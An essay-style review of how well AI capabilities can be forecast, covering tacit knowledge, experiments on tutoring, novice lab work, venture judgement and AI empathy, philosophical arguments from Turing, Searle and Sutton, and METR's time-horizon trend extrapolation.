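Critics of the tacit-knowledge argument can therefore accept everything Polanyi said about people. A system that learns from examples receives many cases together with what a skilled person did in each. Training adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs come close to the person's. The system can pick up regularities in what skilled people do, even those that nobody has stated or could state. Engineers have never written down what makes a face recognisable, but the networks they have trained on labelled photographs recognise faces very well. Autor anticipated this, and described such systems as inferring the rules that people apply tacitly but do not understand.

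*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this reply using records of online mathematics tutoring in which a pupil makes a mistake and a tutor has to respond. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, each with a novice's response and an expert's, and had it write its own guide to how the experts decide. They then tried both guides on new conversations.

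GPT-4o's tutoring responses scored about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale with the guide it had drawn from the records than with the one from the interviews. A guide GPT-4o wrote without the records did no better than the interview guide, so the advantage came from seeing what experts did. The team also gave the guides to people who had never tutored mathematics. These novices scored 0.84 points below the experts with no guide and 0.43 points below with the interview guide. With the guide drawn from the records, the gap disappeared.

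GPT-4o also did most of the scoring, and it may have given higher scores to advice like its own. Cho and colleagues checked the scoring criteria with experienced tutors, which makes this bias less of a concern but doesn't rule it out. If the result holds, the experts knew more than they could tell the interviewers, and a machine recovered some of that knowledge from their behaviour. That would support Polanyi but undermine the forecast that others based on his work.

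In 1988, after neural networks had revived, Dreyfus and his brother pointed out that a set of examples can support many generalisations. They argued that a network will learn the ones people would make only if it shares something of their needs, their bodies and their sense of what is appropriate. This is a more philosophical version of Firestone's worry about shortcuts. The argument is somewhat weaker now, since language models have no bodies and routinely interpret sentences like Bar-Hillel's correctly. With enough text, a system can learn many of the generalisations people make.

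A more lasting reply is that much of what skilled people know leaves no record to learn from. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded from written sources alone, and that those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working one. Some of what they needed had never been written down, and some of it was knowledge the builders didn't realize they had. Companies have a similar problem when experienced staff leave, which Cho and colleagues note is called "corporate amnesia". Their own method depends on a record, and they chose a kind of tutoring conducted entirely in typed messages, so the model could read nearly everything the tutor did. By contrast, a nurse who notices from the doorway that a patient looks worse leaves a short note at most.

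Forecasters can check how much of a skill shows up in data, how much of that data exists, and whether anyone could collect the rest. A person who does the work can often tell how much of the skill shows up in data, even if they can't explain the skill, because they know whether they could do the job from the written file alone.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Biologists often describe laboratory work as a craft that people learn from a mentor. Language models have done extremely well on written tests of this craft. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). If the written test measured the skill, a beginner with such a model should do much better in the laboratory than a beginner without one.

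Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran that experiment and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without technical instruction and could use the internet. One group could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three tasks in a core sequence that models part of the work of making a virus.

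Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had the internet alone (6.6%). This difference is well within chance, and so few people succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a slight hindrance or a considerable help. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked, although this mostly didn't lead to more finished tasks.

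The exam scores were thus a poor guide to performance in the lab, as the tacit-knowledge argument implies, but it's less clear that tacit knowledge was the reason. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that they needed to see someone do the work. But keeping cells alive in culture, the task that specialists had expected to depend most on a mentor's guidance, went much better than planned. Of the people with only the internet, 55.3% managed it, compared with 68.8% of those with models. The models helped least with a task that involved analysing DNA sequences, where they frequently gave wrong answers even though sequences are explicit information. Some participants may also have lacked the knowledge to ask good questions or recognise a bad answer.

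In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions of the trial's results before they came out. They surveyed 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| | Would succeed with internet only | Would succeed with language models too |
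|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, and they overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this doesn't show that virologists are worse forecasters. But it does count against the idea that doing the work keeps forecasters from underrating the tacit knowledge it requires. One explanation, suggested by Polanyi's account, is that experts who no longer notice what they know may also fail to notice what a beginner lacks.

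The virologists knew the work well but not how beginners cope with it. Psychologists study how experts misjudge novices, and their findings might have helped. The superforecasters came closer without special training in that subject, perhaps because they assumed that most people fail at difficult things the first time. The models date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with a newer one.

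### Choosing between new ventures

Business strategists often say that judging a new venture takes a feel for people and markets that comes only with experience. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) report a tournament that tested whether language models could do it anyway. They used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter in the autumn of 2025. Nobody yet knew how much each would raise, so no model could have learned the answer in training. OpenAI's GPT-5, which also competed, condensed every project page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words.

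Each of about 20 language models compared every project with every other and predicted which would raise more. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, and Csaszar and colleagues combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training and professional experience ranked all 30 projects on camera, without technology. The team then measured how well each ranking matched the amounts raised, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average result of guessing.

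The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45 and the worst 0.04, while the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. With only 30 projects, Gemini's lead over the best investor could still be due to chance (p = 0.063), but its lead over the managers almost certainly isn't. Picking the top scorer from 20 models also slightly inflates the models' result. In a second round with 26 new projects and no human participants, the models scored somewhat lower, and the best models from the first round were still among the strongest.

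People did much better at finding the few big successes, which is what an investor cares about most. The five projects that the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's five. Several models scored about the same as the managers or slightly better. The managers' poor overall score came mainly from misjudging the order of mediocre projects.

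A forecaster who predicted that models would judge ventures badly, because such judgement is tacit, would have been wrong about this task. But the task gave evaluators little chance to use tacit knowledge. They couldn't meet the founders or handle the product, and they saw a written summary from which the designers had removed comments and signs of early support. Csaszar and colleagues accept that the sceptics may still be right about ventures with less standard information and slower feedback. The tournament does show that models can be very good at the part of the judgement that relies on written information.

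The mistaken forecaster partly lacked knowledge of the work, since anyone familiar with crowdfunding knows that most backers decide from the project page without meeting the founders. Psychology would also have helped, in a way its advocates seldom stress. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing clinicians' predictions with simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas generally did as well or better. Later researchers attributed this partly to human judges giving different answers to the same question on different days. A forecaster who knew this research would have doubted that the investors were hard to beat, and so would have expected a machine to surpass them sooner. Forecasters who rely on what practitioners say about their intuition tend to assume that the intuition is accurate.

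### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10%. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers had nearly 7,500 vacancies in May 2026. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

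The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton knew a great deal about machines that read images, which was the task his prediction covered. But his advice was about a whole profession, and reading images takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest goes on supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and deciding which images to take. *Prediction Machines*, which Gans co-wrote, lists five roles in medical imaging that people would keep in the short and medium term, and concludes that the case for ending training was far from obvious. Ángel Morales, a Spanish radiologist whom Xataka interviewed for *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, likewise says that Hinton took radiology to be only pattern recognition.

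Hinton went wrong because he lacked knowledge of radiologists' work, not of minds. His first degree was in experimental psychology, and he spent his career on networks inspired by the brain. But most of what he missed wasn't tacit. Any radiologist could have told him how they spend the day, and he could have looked up the rule that Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Other causes lay outside the profession. The population aged, and AI tools made scans cheaper and quicker, which increased demand for them. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 25% rise in radiologists' caseloads between 2018 and early 2025.

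Employment figures can't show whether the prediction about images was right, because radiologists could remain fully employed even if a machine matched them at reading scans. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a model released in 2017, well within Hinton's five years, that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models detect only one condition in one type of image, and a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day. Álvaro Palazón, another radiologist in the Xataka article, says that AI is now about as good as a general radiologist on emergency chest and bone images, but worse than a specialist in that area.

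Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thinks he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to read most images together. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes a stronger claim by Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". No American hospital can test Katz's claim on a large scale while insurers pay only for a physician's reading.

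## The case that performance does not depend on a humanlike mind

CheXNet learned to detect pneumonia from labelled X-rays without being taught what lungs do. People who think forecasters can ignore the human mind consider this typical. In their view, how well a machine does a job is a separate question from how people do it. If they are right, knowing that psychiatrists rely on empathy does not help a forecaster predict what a machine interviewer will be able to do.

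### Turing's test

The mathematician Alan Turing gave this view its classic form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with the question "Can machines think?" and then set it aside. Answering it from how people use the words would turn it into an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He proposed a game instead. In the version now known as the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator often guesses wrong.

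Turing recognised that a machine might lose the imitation game because it thinks very differently from a person, so losing proves little. He considered this a strong objection to the game as a test, but one that nobody need worry about if a machine did play well. Playing well would show that the machine can do what the game requires, by whatever means.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. His date was about twenty-five years too early. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen report that interrogators in five-minute tests took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person.

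Turing replaced a disputed word with a task whose outcome someone can check, which is useful to forecasters. His task is less useful because it rewards resemblance to people. In one of his sample exchanges, the machine waits thirty seconds before adding two numbers and then gets the sum wrong. A machine that added quickly and correctly would reveal that it was a machine, so the game can penalise abilities that a forecaster wants to predict.

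### One function, many mechanisms

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it leads to and how it interacts with other states. On this view, pain is whatever state is normally caused by injury and normally leads to distress and attempts to escape. Hilary Putnam, who did much to develop functionalism in the 1960s, pointed out that an octopus could be in pain even though its nervous system is very different from ours. Philosophers use the term *multiple realisability* for the idea that different physical mechanisms can carry out the same mental function.

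Putnam's claim was about what it takes to have a mind. Forecasters need only the weaker claim that different mechanisms can produce the same results on a task, and there are many examples. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it could examine about 200 million positions a second. A grandmaster examines very few and relies on recognising familiar patterns. Deep Blue also didn't have the limit that working memory places on human planning.

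Even if a different mechanism could do a job, it doesn't follow that anyone will find one, let alone when. People also easily mistake two functions for the same one when they differ in detail. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that multiple realisability looks common partly because philosophers describe minds in broad terms and brains in detail. An octopus's hunger and a person's hunger seem to be the same state until someone compares what each does when hungry. Similarly, a psychiatrist and an interview agent both "take a history", but they may behave quite differently with a patient whose story makes no sense. A forecaster can assume that they do the same job only as far as someone has compared them.

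### The Chinese room

John Searle rejected functionalism, so his Chinese room might seem to threaten any forecast that ignores how minds work. His target was a group of programs that answered questions about short stories. Told that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Some researchers claimed that the program understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against them roughly as follows:

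1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with a rulebook written in English.
2. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. To him they are meaningless shapes.
3. The rulebook tells him which shapes to send back, and he picks them out by their form alone.
4. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.
5. He still understands no Chinese, although he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program.
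6. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The best-known objection is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, but Searle thought this would only give it more symbols. Philosophers still disagree about whether these replies succeed.

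Forecasters don't need to settle that dispute, because it concerns the last two steps. In the fourth step, Searle grants that the machine performs perfectly. His argument depends on this, because it would be unsurprising if a man who answered badly in Chinese didn't understand it. Searle's conclusion therefore can't be a reason to expect a machine to fail.

Searle did think that a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's to have a mind with *intentionality*, the property of being about something. But a machine without those powers could still say all the right things, even if it didn't mean them.

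Searle's argument doesn't show that machines will succeed either. He supposed that someone had written a good enough rulebook. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could, because rules would always need further rules for applying them. Only Dreyfus's argument implies that machines will fail at something, though the two philosophers are often grouped together as critics of AI. Armstrong and colleagues extract some predictions from Searle's paper, but they have to go beyond his main argument.

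### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked to the history of AI for evidence of which methods work in practice. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern that he thinks has recurred over seventy years. Researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program. This helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from a general method that can use more computation. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

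He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and programs full of human knowledge are often too complicated to take advantage of it.

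The first example in Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use what people understand about the game, and they were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov. Some protested that this wasn't how people played. About twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition in the 1970s, statistical models that did more computation beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from images replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

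If Sutton is right, "that isn't how people do it" has been a poor reason to predict that a machine would fail. That counts against some of the forecasts in the previous section, including Levy and Murnane's about driving. But his advice is for people who build AI, not people who forecast it. An engineer may do well to keep psychology out of a program while the person who designs its test still needs psychology. The lesson also doesn't help much in predicting when machines will succeed, since the same pattern took two decades longer in Go than in chess.

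The tasks in his examples are also easier than many jobs because success is easy to score, which gives extra computation a clear target. A game has a winner, and a speech recogniser either gets the words right or doesn't.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in "A Better Lesson", written in the same month, that human ingenuity was still present in these systems. One of his examples was convolution, a design in which a network checks for the same pattern everywhere in an image. Sutton himself lists convolution among the few human ideas that modern vision systems retain. The idea came partly from neuroscience. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early network of this kind on what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. Knowledge of brains therefore helped people build machine vision, although that knowledge was very general.

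### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton doubts that language models are a success of the Bitter Lesson, though many AI researchers regard them as its greatest. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he says that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system should learn what happens when it acts. He argues that they have no goal in the world, so in ordinary use they get no feedback on whether they said the right thing. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he says would be another instance of the lesson.

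Sutton is more generous to language models in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview. He calls them an amazing breakthrough in the use of language and both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, but estimates that language is only about a quarter of intelligence. By then he and Javed had founded a company, Oak Lab, to build an alternative to them, so he has a commercial interest in being right.

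The lesson hasn't changed much, but Sutton now applies it to more kinds of human knowledge. In 2019 he criticised engineers who wrote their own understanding into programs. Language models seem to support that version of the lesson, because they pick up human knowledge through a general learning method, without an engineer having to state it. But the view he gives in interviews implies that they will be overtaken, because the supply of human text is limited. Two forecasters could therefore accept the same essay and make opposite predictions about language models.

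Patel thinks language models could be the starting point for systems that learn from experience. He points out that models trained partly by reinforcement learning have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answers that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to discover the consequences of actions in the physical world. He accepts that starting from human knowledge needn't do any harm, but says that in practice it always has done, because researchers become attached to it.

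The psychiatric interview agent illustrates both Patel's point and Javed's. This language model improved through practice, as Patel would suggest, but it improved more with the simulated patients it had practised on than with psychiatrists playing patients. Javed complains that a person has to notice when simulators are wrong and correct them. In *Thoughts on Sutton*, Patel restates the broader point by describing the environments in which language models practise as playgrounds that people furnished.

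Sutton offers a theory of how animals learn in place of human knowledge. He tells Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would nearly understand human intelligence, and that psychologists have not found imitation to be a basic process of animal learning. Patel counters with anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on hunting in the Arctic. No one could work out alone how to catch a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy the one before. Sutton agrees, but considers this copying a small addition to trial and error.

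That is a disagreement about minds, and the forecast depends on it. Systems trained on human text may go a long way if copying others is a large part of human intelligence, but they should fall short sooner if it is only a small part. Sutton told Sequoia that he treats animal learning as "inspiration but not constraint". That is compatible with his warning to engineers, but he still isn't an example of someone who forecasts without a theory of how minds learn.

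### Tasks that may need more than the right output

The argument that mechanism doesn't matter is safest for narrow tasks with a clear target. For a looser job, such as a psychiatric interview, engineers have to train the system on a substitute for success, and it may miss whatever the substitute leaves out. If this objection is right, scores should fall on cases the designers didn't think of. The psychiatric agent missed emergencies in deliberately difficult cases, which fits this prediction. But engineers can add such cases to the training, so the objection is a reason to expect slower progress on loosely defined jobs and doesn't identify a permanent barrier.

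A different problem is that some acts depend on the relation between the people involved. An apology has to come from whoever did the wrong, so a perfect imitation by someone else isn't an apology. Part of what a patient values in therapy may likewise be that another person has given them time and attention. If this is a point about what the word "therapy" means, a machine's failure to meet the standard would not show up in a transcript. It can still lead to the prediction that people will value the same words less once they learn that a machine produced them, and will sometimes refuse the machine altogether.

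Some neuroscientists tie good judgement to living bodies. Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain. They still did well on intelligence tests but made ruinous personal decisions. He proposed that people choose well partly because bodily feelings mark some options as bad before any reasoning. In 1994 he and his colleagues reported a test in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay large prizes but lose players money overall. Healthy players gradually learned to avoid these decks, while the patients kept choosing them.

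Damasio may be right that people need bodily feelings to make good decisions, but a computer program can learn to avoid the bad decks in this card game without them. It samples the decks and keeps a running average of what each one pays. The game is easy in one respect, however, because every card brings an immediate payout. Few decisions in a psychiatric clinic give such quick feedback, so a program's success at the game is weak evidence about its judgement there.

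Some people who connect the mind with the body do not expect machines to fail. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive, but he treats intelligence as a separate matter, so his view does not imply that machines will fail at any particular task.

A stronger claim is that some abilities require conscious experience. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their field of vision. When asked to guess where a light is, they often do far better than chance, but they seldom act on this information unprompted. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache argued in 2001 that people need consciousness to keep information in mind for long, combine mental operations in new ways and act on their own intentions.

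If machines also needed consciousness for long and unfamiliar tasks, an unconscious machine should do badly at them. The psychiatric agent already conducts long interviews, so one could conclude either that machines don't need consciousness for this or that the agent is conscious. But someone who attributes consciousness to each machine that succeeds can't use consciousness to predict which machines will succeed. To make a forecast, they would need a way to tell whether a machine is conscious that doesn't depend on how well it does the task.

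### Compassion without feeling

Empathy is a good test of the claim about experience, since most people assume that compassionate words come from someone who feels something. Psychologists use "empathy" to mean several things, including working out what another person feels, sharing the feeling and wanting to help. If a compassionate reply required feelings, and AI systems have none, readers who don't know who wrote each reply should rate an AI's replies below a person's.

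*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments, with 556 people, on how compassionate AI and human replies seem. The researchers wrote ten short accounts of personal experiences, half of them happy and half unhappy, and collected replies from an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and from people. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the best five of ten volunteers. In the last two, they came from five crisis-line responders trained to support people in distress. Participants read pairs of replies, rated each for compassion on a five-point scale and said which was better. In the second and third experiments, the researchers told only some participants who had written each reply.

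| | Source hidden | Source known |
|---|---|---|
| AI's lead in compassion over selected volunteers | 0.65 points | 0.27 points |
| AI's lead in compassion over crisis responders | 0.83 points | 0.38 points |
| Preferred the AI's reply to a volunteer's | 68% | 57% |
| Preferred the AI's reply to a crisis responder's | 74% | 62% |

The AI's replies scored higher in every comparison, although their lead fell by more than half when people knew the source. In the fourth experiment, where everyone knew the source, the AI still scored 3.91 and the crisis responders 3.41.

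The comparison was somewhat unfair to the crisis responders. They normally work by telephone, where they can speak and respond to the caller's voice, but here they had to write a single message to a stranger. Firestone's warning about judging competence from performance applies to people too. The raters were also reading about other people's troubles, and someone in distress might judge the replies differently.

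In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of telling people that a reply came from a person or from an AI. Their nine studies had 6,282 participants, and an AI wrote all the replies. In one experiment, described in Nautilus, 1,000 people shared a recent emotional experience. Half expected a reply from ChatGPT and half from a person. Those who thought a person had replied reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. Across the studies, people rated the same kind of message as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed it came from a person. According to Rubin and colleagues, the difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Participants also valued a reply less when they suspected that a person had used AI to write it.

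In the first three studies of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died. They then picked a reply from one of two decks, accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". They chose the human deck 57.1%, 57.8% and 62.1% of the time. In a fourth study, participants were asked about events in their own lives, and they again chose human replies a modest majority of the time.

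Yet participants gave the AI replies higher ratings. In the first study, the AI led by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale, and participants thought it had put more effort into its replies. The human writers in the first two studies were undergraduate research assistants. When Wenger and colleagues switched to the human replies that Ovsyannikova's team had collected, the AI's lead in empathy shrank from 0.83 points to 0.18. The situations and the AI's replies also changed, so better human writing may not explain the whole drop. Participants also rated only replies from the deck they had chosen, so they may have given the AI some of its high ratings when they were already well disposed towards it.

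*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Desmond Ong and colleagues, finds the same pattern in the wider research. People rate AI-written responses higher than human-written ones, but labeling a response as AI lowers its rating, and people still prefer empathy from humans.

If current systems have no feelings, as these researchers assume, the blind ratings are strong evidence that a system doesn't need feelings to write short messages that readers find compassionate. They don't show that feelings were unnecessary altogether, because language models learned to write this way from people, many of whom were describing or responding to real distress. The effect of the label supports the objection about relations between people, and since the wording doesn't cause that effect, better wording may not remove it.

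### What this means for the psychiatric interview

Patients will usually know that they are talking to a machine, so the relevant results are those from people who knew the source. These results suggest that a text-based interviewer can seem caring to many patients, and that a forecaster shouldn't predict failure just because the machine feels nothing. Few of the psychiatrists whom Doraiswamy and colleagues surveyed in 2019 thought future technology could provide empathetic care. There is evidence only that machines can do the written part of such care, but the psychiatrists still seem to have underestimated how soon machines would learn to express empathy.

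Sounding compassionate can also conflict with interviewing well. A patient who believes his neighbours are poisoning him may feel understood if the interviewer agrees. A reader might rate that reply as compassionate, but a psychiatrist would consider it a serious mistake. None of these experiments tested whether the writer noticed danger, and some of the worst failures of Schmidgall's agent were failures to notice it.

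The preference for people matters more for a forecast that AI will replace clinicians. Participants in the choice experiments chose the AI around 40% of the time, but these were low-stakes decisions about a single message. Someone seeking help for a psychiatric illness may care much more about whether a person is listening.

Knowing the listener is a machine could also change what patients reveal. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may disclose more to a chatbot because they don't expect it to judge them. Other patients might hold back because they don't believe it cares. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients to an agent or a clinician and comparing what they disclose, especially about suicidal thoughts.

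## How far trends alone predict AI capabilities

A forecaster can avoid the argument about minds by measuring what AI systems do, plotting the scores against time and extending the line. If this produces good forecasts, forecasters don't need a theory of intelligence. Other technologies give some reason for optimism. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) reviewed research on technology forecasting and found that short-term forecasts generally do better than long-term ones, that quantitative forecasts do better than those without numbers, and that a simple exponential curve fits progress in many technologies surprisingly well. He added that choosing the right thing to measure isn't always easy.

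### Scaling laws

The smoothest curves in AI relate a model's error to the resources used to train it. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. Its error, called the *loss*, is lower the more probability it gave to the word that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of three quantities: the computation used in training, the amount of training text, and the size of the model. For computation *C*, their result was roughly

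$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. These *scaling laws* are accurate enough to plan with. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation.

A language model's loss is an average over every kind of text, so forecasters can't tell from it which abilities a model will gain. A slightly lower loss could come from better spelling or better algebra. Abilities that take several steps can also improve abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time.

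OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes a test on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did very well. In the test, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when luck made the outcome misleading. Even a forecaster who knew GPT-4's loss in advance would have predicted failure by extending the trend on this test.

### Timing people to measure machines

Trends in test scores are closer to what forecasters want to know, but each trend soon ends. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems master each test within a few years, and that researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. METR put easy and hard tests on one scale by measuring how long each task takes a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that this time strongly predicts whether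 a model will succeed. Models from early 2025 almost always completed tasks that took people under four minutes and rarely completed those that took over four hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. An AI system attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to its successes and failures:

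$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. Because of the logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from one minute to two.

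The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 0.69, which makes the odds of success equal to *h* divided by *t*. Its odds are even on a four-hour task, 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1 (a probability of 80%) on a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Neither horizon measures how long the system works, and METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

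METR found that the horizons of the best models had grown roughly exponentially since 2019. The *doubling time* is the number of days the horizon takes to double. If it starts at *h*₀ and the doubling time is *d*, then after *x* days it should be

$$h(x) = h_0 \times 2^{x/d}$$

### A forecast worked through

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. In its January update, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes and listed three doubling times, each for a trend with a different start date. Each doubling time gives a forecast for Opus 4.6.

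| Trend begins in | Doubling time | Growth in 73 days | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.29 times | 6.9 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 1.47 times | 7.9 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 1.77 times | 9.4 hours |

METR reported 11 hours 59 minutes. All three forecasts were too low, the fastest by about a fifth and the slowest by over 40%.

The measurements are too imprecise to show which trend was right. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and extending the fastest trend from those limits gives a forecast of 5 to 21.5 hours for its successor. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains all three forecasts. The starting value also dates from before March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its analysis and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would lower the fastest trend's forecast to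 7.6 hours.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, made the same kind of projection for a longer period. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Her forecast may well have been too low, but METR could not reliably measure by how much because its tasks had become too easy.

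Even so, anyone who extended the trend line in late 2025 correctly expected that within months AI systems would be doing software tasks that take a person most of a working day. Making that prediction didn't require any view about how programmers think.

### Where the measurement strains

Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, so the other times are estimates. A month later, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. Such models fail too few tasks to fix the upper end of the fitted curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the result for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

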